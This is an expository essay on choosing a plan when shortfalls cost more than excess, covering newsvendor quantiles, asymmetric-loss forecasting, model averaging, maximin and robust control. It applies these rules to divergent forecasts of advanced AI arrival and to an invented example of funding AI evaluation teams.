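# Which forecast to plan on when too little costs more than too much, with advanced AI as the main case

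## Several forecasts and one commitment

Planning under uncertainty means committing money, staff or equipment before anyone knows how much will be needed. A hospital settles its winter staffing in the autumn, and an electricity company orders a power station years before its customers need the power. Such planners usually have several forecasts that disagree, all made by competent people with defensible methods. They still have to choose one level of preparation and live with it whichever forecast comes true.

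The choice is harder when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In an epidemic, having too many hospital beds wastes money, while having too few leads to deaths. Some planners therefore plan for the highest projection, meaning the forecast that calls for the most preparation among those they consider. Governments, companies and charities preparing for advanced AI now face an extreme form of this problem, because serious forecasts of when AI will outperform human experts range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond.

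### A forecast is not a plan

The test of a forecast is its accuracy, but a plan is a commitment to prepare, so its test is how people fare under it, whether or not the event happens. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor's best single forecast is "no eruption", which has an 80% chance of being right. A plan based on that forecast, with no evacuation routes or shelters, would still be a bad one, because an eruption would do great harm to an unprepared town and the routes would have cost little. The forecast doesn't account for either the harm or the cost.

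Forecasts of dates raise the same difficulty. Ord takes the probability distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, had given at the time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. (Ord's own distribution is broader still, with a median of 2038.) Ord thinks it would clearly be a mistake to act as if AI will arrive in the next term just because that term is the most likely. A planner who did so would have no hedge against earlier arrival and would make no use of the extra years if AI arrived later.

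The median is the single forecast that makes the average error as small as possible. That is what a planner wants only if being a year late does as much harm as being a year early. If a safeguard arriving three years late leads to far more harm than one arriving three years early, the date to plan on is earlier than the median, even though the forecast itself hasn't changed.

Two planners can therefore accept the same forecast and rightly act differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. They add that planners have constraints and limited options as well as beliefs. They advise using AI forecasts as defence staffs use scenarios when they develop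 responses to a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Forecasts and plans also get mixed up before they reach the planner. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. A ministry considering such a step cannot read those dates as a prediction of what will happen after it acts. Some public forecasts are also partly warnings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, and he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If a forecaster gives an earlier date than they believe in order to encourage preparation, and a planner then adds a safety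 margin, the plan includes the same caution twice.

### Known odds, unknown odds and rival models

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people can work out the odds, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting many similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires to set premiums. He used "uncertainty" for nearly unique situations, where neither method works. Forecasters of human-level AI have no past arrivals to count.

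Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg showed, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), that people treat known and unknown odds differently even when the stakes are identical. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for correctly betting on either red or black, many people pick red. Offered the same prize for betting on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", many of the same people pick "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow wins under either bet and cancels out. Both favoured bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Decision theorists still disagree about whether this preference is a mistake or a sensible response to limited information, and the disagreement carries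 over to the rules for choosing a plan.

Ellsberg's urn is a fairly simple case, since everybody agrees on its contents apart from one number. Model uncertainty is harder to deal with, because the planner has several forecasting models and does not know which, if any, is right. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an unusually clear example that January. METR tracks an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their growth can be summarized as a doubling time. METR's revised estimates gave three different doubling times, depending on how far back the trend line starts.

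| Start of the trend line | Doubling time | Growth over two years | A 320-minute horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | about 13-fold | about 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 48-fold | about 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold | about 1,600 hours |

The last two columns compound each trend from 320 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the January table. They are not METR's predictions. After two years, the slowest trend leads to tasks of just under two working weeks and the fastest to tasks that fill most of a working year. An institution would prepare quite differently for these two outcomes.

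The usual error bars do not capture this. METR's confidence interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. The interval shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of tasks, for a given starting year. It leaves out doubt about which starting year to use, which amounts to doubt about whether the recent speed-up will last. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR replaced its old suite of 170 tasks with a new one of 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the set of AI models behind the two figures also differed slightly.

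A planner might assign probabilities to the three trends and treat the decision as a lottery. A group cannot do this under deep uncertainty, which means that its members cannot agree on the models, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Each member can always write down a probability, as a strict Bayesian would point out, but a ministry or a board has to act on a number its members share or find a way to act without one. Different definitions explain part of the disagreement about AI, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk.

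### How far apart the AI forecasts are

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, put the median at 2047. Readers often drop the condition, but the experts' outright chance by 2039 is only about 20% (25% of 80%), and it reaches one half somewhat after 2050.

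The newest forecast from the AI Futures Project is much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That is roughly an even chance within fourteen months, compared with the panel's median expert forecast of about one chance in five by 2039.

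The two groups are forecasting slightly different things. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, be on sale, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The AI Futures milestone requires greater ability but has no price limit. Its date is nevertheless earlier, so the difference in required ability does not explain the gap. The panel's price limit, the wait for a majority of panellists to agree, and the AI Futures assumption of no slowdown all help explain it, but they seem unlikely to account for two decades.

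In other cases, the choice of definition can change a forecast a great deal. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changes in wording within a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

Timing also explains some of the gap, because the expert panel answered half a year before the evidence that changed the AI Futures forecasts. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put the median date for an "automated coder", a less demanding milestone, at mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. In August the group estimated that date in three ways, got similar answers and became somewhat more confident. METR then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*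 (2026). As Lifland and colleagues report it, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The agreement in August was weaker evidence than it looked, because all three methods had fed into that one model.

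It is hard for an outsider to judge how far to rely on the METR assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the assessment "is missing too much". METR's later update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult.

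The best case for a slower forecast comes from records of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. He estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and about nine minutes at Google, both at an 80% success rate. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. But OpenAI's data can also support a faster forecast. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. That is still far below 80%, but the rate doubled in seven months. Most forecasts of the last eighteen months proved too slow, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, though that does not settle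 which forecast is right now.

For a flood or an epidemic, the highest projection is the one with the largest number. For AI it is usually the one with the earliest date or the fastest growth, so its number may be the smallest, such as 89 days rather than 196, or 2027 rather than 2050. Earlier arrival leaves less time to build safeguards, and faster growth means that more of them have to be ready by any given date. Slow preparations are an exception. If a research programme needs ten years to produce results, a forecast of 2027 makes it look useless rather than urgent.

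### The evaluation-teams example

This example uses invented numbers to compare rules for choosing a plan. An institute funds teams that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Recruiting and training a team takes two years. This delay between deciding to add preparation and having it ready is called the lead time, and it means the institute must decide now how many teams to have ready in two years. Its three forecasting models predict a need for 20, 40 and 100 teams.

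Each team costs 1 million dollars. Each team that is needed but missing leads to 10 million dollars of harm from dangerous models that nobody tested in time. The institute saves the 1 million it would have spent on that team, so the net loss, called the shortfall cost, is 9 million dollars per missing team. A team that turns out not to be needed wastes its funding but does no other damage, so the excess cost is 1 million dollars per unneeded team.

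Suppose the institute funds 40 teams. If the need is 30, it has wasted 10 million dollars. If the need is 50, being ten teams short causes 100 million in harm but saves 10 million, for a net loss of 90 million. The example assumes that each missing team adds the same harm, which a real institute could not count on, and that no team can be hired late at a higher price. The institute also doesn't know how likely each of the three models is to be right, or whether the true need might be a number none of them predicts.

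## Minimising expected cost, and when that means taking the highest forecast

The standard method in economics and operations research is to give each forecast a probability and choose the plan with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of its possible costs weighted by their probabilities. An organisation that makes many such decisions will usually spend least in the long run this way. For one-off decisions, defenders of the method rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they had given each outcome a number and were maximising its expected value. The method uses costs in dollars in place of those numbers, but for a hospital or a ministry these costs are partly a matter of judgement, as Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) acknowledged in *Optimal Inventory Policy*.

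### The case for one more team

Suppose the institute has planned for a certain number of evaluation teams and is considering one more. If it turns out to need more teams than planned, the extra team saves a net 9 million dollars. If not, the institute has wasted 1 million. Call the probability that it needs more *p*. The extra team then brings an average gain of 9*p* million dollars and an average loss of 1 − *p* million, so it is worth adding if 9*p* is larger than 1 − *p*, which is true when *p* is above 0.1. The institute should keep adding teams until the chance of needing still more has fallen to 10%.

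The same comparison works for any pair of costs. The planner stops when the probability of having enough reaches the critical ratio:

critical ratio = shortfall cost ÷ (shortfall cost + excess cost) = 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9

The right plan here is therefore the 0.9 quantile of the need, the level that the need has a 90% chance of staying at or below. If the need can take only a few values, the probability of having enough may jump from below 0.9 to above it. The right plan is then the smallest number that gives at least a 0.9 probability of having enough. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) states the rule in this form.

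The name "newsvendor" comes from a street seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning and cannot sell the leftovers tomorrow. *Operational Research* (2023), a large review of the field, traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1888 considered how much cash a bank should hold against unpredictable withdrawals. Arrow and colleagues put the problem in general form at a RAND conference in the summer of 1950. Their "inventories" went beyond shop stock to include stand-by equipment and "disposable reserves of manpower", which fairly describes the evaluation teams. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) derives the same rule for protective measures. If a unit of protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the user should buy protection up to the 0.9 quantile. Electricity grid operators can use this rule to set their reserves against swings in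 renewable power.

Porteus (2008), in *The Newsvendor Problem*, lists the rule's conditions: the need is random, the planner must fix the amount before learning the need, and the consequences of having too much and too little are known. The basic model also covers a single period, which *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) calls one of its key shortcomings, since a real business carries on the next day. A single period is more reasonable for the institute than for a newsagent, because the institute's two-year lead time prevents it from making up a shortage when the need appears. If it could, it would have less reason to hire so many teams at the start.

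### Solving the example

Suppose the institute gives a probability of 0.5 to the forecast of 20 teams, 0.3 to 40 and 0.2 to 100. A plan of 40 teams costs 40 million dollars in funding. It also leaves a 20% chance of being 60 teams short, and at 10 million dollars of harm per missing team, that adds 120 million on average, for a total of 160 million. The table shows the same calculation for other plans, and for a second set of probabilities that puts less weight on the highest forecast.

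| Plan | Expected cost with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (million dollars) | Expected cost with probabilities 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08 (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 teams | 240 | 148 |
| 40 teams | 160 | 88 |
| 42 teams | 158 | 88.4 |
| 100 teams | 100 | 100 |

With the first set of probabilities, the best plan is 100 teams, even though the institute thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't need them all. Each team beyond the fortieth costs 1 million and has a 20% chance of preventing 10 million in harm, so it saves a net 1 million on average, and the sixty extra teams save 60 million. With the second set, the chance is 8%, so each extra team prevents only 0.8 million in harm on average. The sixty together would lose 12 million on average, so the best plan is 40 teams.

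In general, the highest of several point forecasts (forecasts that give a single number) is the right plan when its probability exceeds 1 minus the critical ratio. In the example, that threshold is 10%. If a shortfall cost no more than an excess, the highest forecast would need a probability above 50%. The threshold would be 25% if a shortfall cost three times as much as an excess, and 1% if it cost 99 times as much.

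The institute doesn't need an exact probability. A planner who gives the highest forecast a 15% probability and one who gives it 60% should both fund 100 teams. A mistake near the threshold also costs little. If the true probability is 8% and the institute funds 100 teams anyway, it loses 12 million on average compared with the best plan. The loss is larger if the true probability is 20% and the institute judges it to be 8%, because it then funds only 40 teams and loses 60 million on average.

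The condition does not depend on the size of the highest forecast, because it assumes that every missing team adds the same harm. If the top model predicted a need for 1,000 teams instead of 100, a probability of 20% would justify funding all 1,000, and a probability of 8% would still leave the best plan at 40. The size of the highest forecast does matter under a fixed penalty, which Arrow and colleagues also consider, where the harm is the same whether the organisation is one unit short or fifty. Suppose a single gap in testing is enough for a dangerous model to get out, and that this does 400 million dollars of harm however many teams are missing. With the first set of probabilities, 40 teams would cost 120 million on average and 100 teams would cost 100 million, so the highest forecast would still be the best plan. But if the top model predicted 1,000 teams, covering it would cost 1,000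 million, and the institute should stay at 40.

### Forecasts that lean to one side on purpose

Economists arrived at the same quantile by asking which forecast is best when errors in one direction cost more. Statisticians had usually assumed that the cost of an error grows with its square, so that a shortfall and an excess of the same size are equally bad. Granger (1969), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, thought this unrealistic for economics and management. He showed that when the quantity being forecast follows a bell curve whose spread never changes, the forecast with the lowest expected cost is the mean plus a constant, which deliberately biases the forecast in the less costly direction.

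*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) extends the result to cases where the spread changes. The right margin then grows when the future is harder to predict and shrinks when it is easier. In quiet periods, a fixed margin can even do worse than no margin. So a planner who adds a customary 30% to the central forecast every year will prepare too much in predictable years and possibly too little in the others. The paper also points out that when costs are proportional to the size of the error, at one rate for shortfalls and another for excesses, the best forecast is the quantile at the critical ratio, whatever the shape of the distribution.

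For a bell curve, this means planning a certain number of standard deviations (a measure of the typical error) above the mean. Cain and Janssen (1995) tabulate the figures in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*. The margin is 0.67 standard deviations if a shortfall costs three times as much as an excess, 1.34 if it costs ten times as much, and 2.33 if it costs a hundred times as much. Raising the cost ratio from ten to a hundred adds only about one standard deviation because the bell curve has thin tails. A distribution with a real chance of extreme values would require a much larger increase.

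Cain and Janssen also tried the method with an estate agent. They asked the agent what it would cost to value a house too high or too low, and found that overvaluing cost about 1.5 times as much as undervaluing. The agent should therefore quote below the expected price, by roughly 2,000 dollars on houses that sold for an average of 110,000. Unequal costs are a reason to lean towards the cheaper error, which sometimes means choosing a lower figure.

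With dates, being ready too early is the less serious error. If each year late were nine times as bad as each year early, a planner should aim for the date that leaves a 10% chance of being too late. In Kokotajlo's distribution that date was 2027, three years before his median, provided his 80% interval left 10% on either side, as such intervals usually do.

### What an average leaves out

Averaging forecasts that disagree, as many people do, can produce a poor plan because the average hides the disagreement. In the first version of the example, the weighted average is 42 teams, and planning on it costs 158 million dollars, against 100 million for the highest forecast. If all three models had predicted 42 teams, the average would also be 42, and 42 would be the right number to fund. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell these two situations apart, and no standard correction to it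 will work in both.

According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), early researchers who averaged forecasts chose the weights to minimise the mean squared error, a measure that treats too much and too little alike. One of the founding papers, by Bates and Granger, appeared in 1969, the same year as Granger's work on unequal costs. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) argues that a forecast is the whole probability distribution, and that choosing a single number from it is already a decision. The mean is the right number if costs grow with the square of the error, the median if they grow in proportion to the error at the same rate in both directions, and a higher or lower quantile if the two rates differ.

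The remedy is to combine the distributions before choosing a number. In Bayesian model averaging, the planner gives each model a starting probability, adjusts it according to how well the model predicted the data that have since come in, and then adds up the models' distributions, each weighted by its adjusted probability. If two models start with equal probabilities and one gave twice as high a probability to what actually happened, it ends up with twice the other's weight. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) presents this as a direct consequence of the laws of probability, just like averaging over the unknown numbers within a model. The combined distribution keeps the 20% chance of needing 100 teams, which determines the plan.

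The plan can also depend on how the distributions are combined. Adding up the weighted probabilities gives a linear pool, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes as the prevalent method. Some forecasters average the quantiles instead, taking each model's 0.9 quantile, for example, and averaging those. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* notes that this gives a narrower result. In the example the result is far too narrow, because each model predicts a single number, so all its quantiles equal that number and their weighted average is 42 again. The institute should use the linear pool, because it believes that one model is roughly right and the others are wrong. Averaging quantiles makes sense if the models are noisy readings of the same thing.

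The weights cause trouble too. Equal weights are the usual benchmark, including for stock decisions, as *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) notes. With a critical ratio of 0.9 and equal weights, a planner who consults nine point forecasts or fewer will always adopt the highest, because it gets at least 11% of the weight. With eleven different forecasts, the highest gets only 9%, and the planner adopts a lower one. The number of teams should not depend on how many consultants the institute happened to hire. Estimated weights do not fully solve this. *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that the weights in Bayesian model averaging ignore correlations between the forecasts, so three models built on the same assumption can count as three independent forecasts.

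That review also raises the possibility that every model under consideration is wrong. A planner can allow for this by assigning some probability to needs that no model predicts. If the institute thinks there is a 5% chance that it will need more than 100 teams, the best plan does not change, but if it thinks the chance is above 10%, it should fund more teams than any of its models predicts it will need.

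### When the right plan is above every forecast

The same thing can happen without any unknown model, because each forecast has an error. Suppose each model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a fifth of its forecast, so the top model predicts 100 teams, give or take 20. With the original probabilities, this model has a 20% chance of being the right one, and if it is, the need is as likely to be above 100 as below. The chance of needing more than 100 teams is then 10%, and the best plan is still exactly 100.

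If the top model's probability rises to 30%, the best plan becomes 109 teams, more than any model's central forecast. Raising the cost ratio to 99 to one, with the original probabilities, also takes the best plan above every central forecast, to about 133 teams. In general, the best plan exceeds the highest point forecast when the probability of the top model, multiplied by the chance that its forecast is too low, is more than 1 minus the critical ratio. If the top model is as likely to be too high as too low, its probability must be above 20% in the example. If it tends to forecast too low, as most recent AI forecasts did, a lower probability is enough.

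Forecast errors can also lower the best plan. If the top model has a probability of 15%, the highest point forecast passes the simple test, but the best plan is lower, at about 91 teams. With the second set of probabilities, the best plan rises from 40 teams to about 52 because the middle model may be too low. The 10% threshold is therefore exact only when each forecast is a single number. When each has a range, the best plan changes more smoothly with the probabilities, and "the highest forecast" only roughly describes the quantile to plan on.

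### Whose probabilities?

The main objection to this method is that nobody can defend the probabilities. A newsagent has hundreds of past mornings to count. Arrow and colleagues assume that the organisation knows the distribution of demand, and most later theory rests on the same assumption. The institute has three models and no record of which kind tends to be right. Its 0.2 is somebody's judgement, and if a colleague prefers 0.08, the plan falls from 100 teams to 40. A director who wanted a large programme from the start could pick a probability that justifies it. Critics make this complaint especially forcefully about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

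Bayesians reply that every choice implies some probabilities, whether or not the planner writes them down. Given the costs in the example, an institute that funds 100 teams is acting as if the highest forecast has at least a 10% chance of being right, and one that funds 40 is acting as if it has at most 10%. An institute that refuses to name a probability still has to fund some number of teams, so it may as well find out what it would have to believe for that number to be sensible.

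Arrow and colleagues similarly argued that choosing an acceptable probability of running out of stock implies a judgement about how much damage a shortage would do. Some earlier writers had set stocks by such a probability without stating that cost. If demand follows a bell curve and the harm grows in proportion to the shortage, an organisation that stocks two standard deviations above average demand is treating each missing unit as 44 times as costly as buying and storing one. At three standard deviations, it is treating each missing unit as 740 times as costly. Arrow and colleagues recommended working out both the cost implied by a chosen probability and the probability implied by an estimated cost, since most organisations outside commerce can estimate the damage only roughly, and a strange implied probability may show that the estimate is off.

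The reply works well against a planner who claims to have no view, but it is weaker as a defence of any particular number. A plan reveals only a combination of beliefs and values, so an institute that funds 40 teams may doubt the highest forecast or care less about the harm, and an outsider cannot tell which. The reply also covers only one choice at a time, and many people make pairs of bets on Ellsberg's urn that fit no single set of probabilities. If one board member gives the highest forecast a 5% chance and another gives it 30%, they can both calculate the best plan correctly and still disagree about whether to fund 60 teams.

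## Guarding against the worst case: maximin and the precautionary principle

Some decision theorists think a board whose members disagree about the probability of the highest forecast, with one saying 5% and another 30%, should stop looking for a single number. They object that the expected-cost calculation ignores how good the evidence for a probability is. An institute that gives the highest forecast a probability of 0.2 based on a colleague's guess will fund 100 teams, and so will an institute that has seen such forecasts come true in 200 cases out of 1,000. These theorists believe that a planner with poor evidence should give more weight to the bad outcomes that the evidence can't exclude. Their most cautious rule uses no probabilities, and milder versions let the planner keep a range of them.

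### Planning for the worst outcome on the list

The statistician Abraham Wald gave the cautious rule, maximin, its mathematical form in the 1940s and in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The planner finds the worst result each plan could have and chooses the plan whose worst result is least bad. If u(a, s) is the value of plan a when the true state of the world is s, the planner looks for

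max over a of [ min over s of u(a, s) ]

When the results are costs, maximin means choosing the plan with the smallest maximum cost. Wald thought the rule reasonable for an experimenter who has no prior probabilities or doesn't know them.

In the evaluation-teams example, the worst case is a need for 100 teams. Planning for 20 teams would then cost 820 million dollars, planning for 40 would cost 640 million, and planning for 100 would cost 100 million, so a maximin planner funds 100. The board can reach this answer without agreeing on the probabilities.

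The rule does badly when a shortfall costs little. Suppose each missing team causes 1.1 million dollars of harm instead of 10 million. A team costs 1 million to fund, so the shortfall cost is only 0.1 million per team, and the critical ratio falls from 0.9 to about 0.09.

| Plan | Worst cost, 10 million of harm per missing team | Worst cost, 1.1 million of harm per missing team | Expected cost, 1.1 million of harm, probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
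|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teams | 820 | 108 | 44.2 |
| 40 teams | 640 | 106 | 53.2 |
| 100 teams | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The plan with the lowest expected cost is now 20 teams, but a maximin planner still funds 100, spending about $56 million more on average to cut the worst possible cost from $108 million to $100 million. Very few people would defend this choice. Minimax regret, which compares each plan with the best one in hindsight, leads to a much smaller programme.

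The answer also depends heavily on which forecasts are on the list. If a missing team does even slightly more harm than it would have cost, a maximin planner has to plan on the highest forecast, however little anyone believes it. If somebody adds a forecast of 1,000 teams, the planner has to fund 1,000.

### A range of probabilities

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that lies between maximin and expected cost. Their planner works with a set of probability distributions, C, instead of just one. For each plan f, the planner finds the distribution P in the set that gives the worst average result, and then ranks the plans by those worst averages:

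value of f = min over P in C of [ expected value of u(f) under P ]

If the set contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule becomes maximin, because one of those distributions puts all the probability on the worst outcome.

The rule explains the popular choices with Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 60 in 90. A bet on red wins 30 times in 90, while a bet on black might never win, so the planner picks red. "Red or yellow" might win only 30 times in 90, while "black or yellow" wins 60 times in 90, so the planner picks "black or yellow".

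Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from conditions on how people choose. They weakened the classical independence condition, which requires someone who prefers f to g to still prefer f after mixing each of them, in the same known proportions, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is equally good whatever the state of the world. They also added a condition called uncertainty aversion, which requires someone indifferent between two options to like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If they toss a fair coin to decide, their chance of winning is exactly 30 in 90, however many of the sixty balls are black, and the condition allows them to prefer this known chance to either bet.

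The institute's board could use this rule by keeping the whole range of probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.30, for the forecast of 100 teams. Suppose it splits the remaining probability five to three between 20 and 40 teams, as before. As the probability of 100 teams rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the average cost of funding 40 teams rises from 70 million to 220 million dollars, and that of funding 20 rises from about 131 million to 313 million. Funding 100 always costs 100 million, which is less than the highest average cost of either alternative, so the board funds 100.

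Unlike maximin, this rule does not always lead to the highest forecast. With a range from 2% to 9%, the board would choose a plan of 40 teams, whose average cost would be at most 94 million. With the original range but harm of only 1.1 million per missing team, it would choose 20 teams. In the example as first described, the board only has to agree on whether the top of the range is above 10%, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

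The drawback is that the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. If nine members say 5% and one says 30%, the board still funds 100 teams, whereas the average estimate of 7.5% would lead it to fund 40. Members who want a large programme also have a reason to exaggerate. The board therefore needs a standard for which probabilities to admit to the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not provide one, because it shows only that people who choose in a certain way act as if they had such a set.

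### Doubting the forecast by a measured amount

Engineers first developed robust control to design systems that still work when the model behind them is slightly wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it to economic decisions. Their planner has one model, regards it as an approximation, and wants a plan that does tolerably well if a nearby model is the true one. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) treats the problem as a game against an opponent who distorts the model, and connects it to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

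A lecture on the subject, QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, sets out two versions. Let πᵢ be the model's probability for outcome i and uᵢ the value of the plan in that outcome. The opponent multiplies each probability by a factor mᵢ, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. In one version the opponent has a fixed budget for distortion, η:

value = min over m of Σ πᵢmᵢuᵢ, subject to Σ πᵢmᵢ log mᵢ ≤ η

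In the other, the opponent can distort as much as they like but pays a price, θ:

value = min over m of Σ πᵢmᵢ(uᵢ + θ log mᵢ)

The quantity Σ πᵢmᵢ log mᵢ is the relative entropy. It is zero if the opponent leaves the model unchanged and grows with the distortion. A planner who trusts the model completely sets η at zero or θ at infinity, and both versions then reduce to expected utility. A larger η or a smaller θ expresses more distrust. In the version with the penalty θ, the opponent does best by making mᵢ proportional to exp(−uᵢ/θ), which raises the probability of bad outcomes, especially the worst ones.

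Suppose the institute starts with probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, for which the plan with the lowest expected cost is 40 teams. A relative entropy of only about 0.0025 is enough to raise the 0.08 to the threshold of 0.10. With any larger budget for distortion, the best plan jumps from 40 teams to 100. In the version with a price, the best plan changes more gradually. It is about 75 teams if θ is 1,000 million dollars, and about 95 if θ is 200 million. The more teams the institute funds, the less harm the opponent can do by exaggerating the top forecast, so the distortion shrinks. The institute stops adding teams when the distorted probability has fallen to 10%. Because the distorted probability depends on the plan, the institute shouldn't publish it as a forecast.

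Economists often set the amount of distrust by asking which distortions would be hard to detect in the data. This works for interest rates, which have decades of monthly figures. The institute has no record of past needs for evaluation teams, so its data would rule out few distortions. The method also offers no protection against outcomes that the model gives zero probability, because moving any probability to them makes the relative entropy infinite. If the institute lists only 20, 40 and 100 teams as possible needs, it will be unprepared for a need of 1,000, however much it distrusts its model.

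In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent later separated doubts about the weights on several models from doubts about the models themselves, and showed how a planner can guard against both. The institute has reason for both doubts. Its probability of 0.2 for the top model may be wrong, and even if that model is the best of the three, the need could turn out to be 130 teams.

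### What the precautionary principle settles

Diplomats and environmental lawyers turned to worst-case reasoning because damage might become irreversible before scientists could prove that it was coming. In 1991, an ambassador speaking for small island states in the climate negotiations said that these states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). The next year, governments agreed in the Rio Declaration that when the environment may suffer grave or permanent harm, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify putting off cost-effective measures to prevent it.

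The Rio wording removes one excuse for delay, but it doesn't specify how much to prepare. An institute that accepts it still has to choose between 40 and 100 teams, even though it can no longer justify staying at 20 by saying that nobody has proved it needs more.

Stronger versions treat uncertainty about a serious harm as a positive reason to act. The strongest put the burden of proof on whoever wants to pursue a risky activity. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, activities should not proceed when their potential harmful effects are not fully understood. Under such a rule, a company would have to show that its AI model is safe before releasing it, regardless of any forecast. Courts have been less willing to go this far. In its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary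 approach might be relevant but declined to reverse the burden of proof.

### When maximin is reasonable

The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin in a 1975 critique of the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should take the job at home, because dying in a crash is worse than having a bad job. Harsanyi argued that anybody who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

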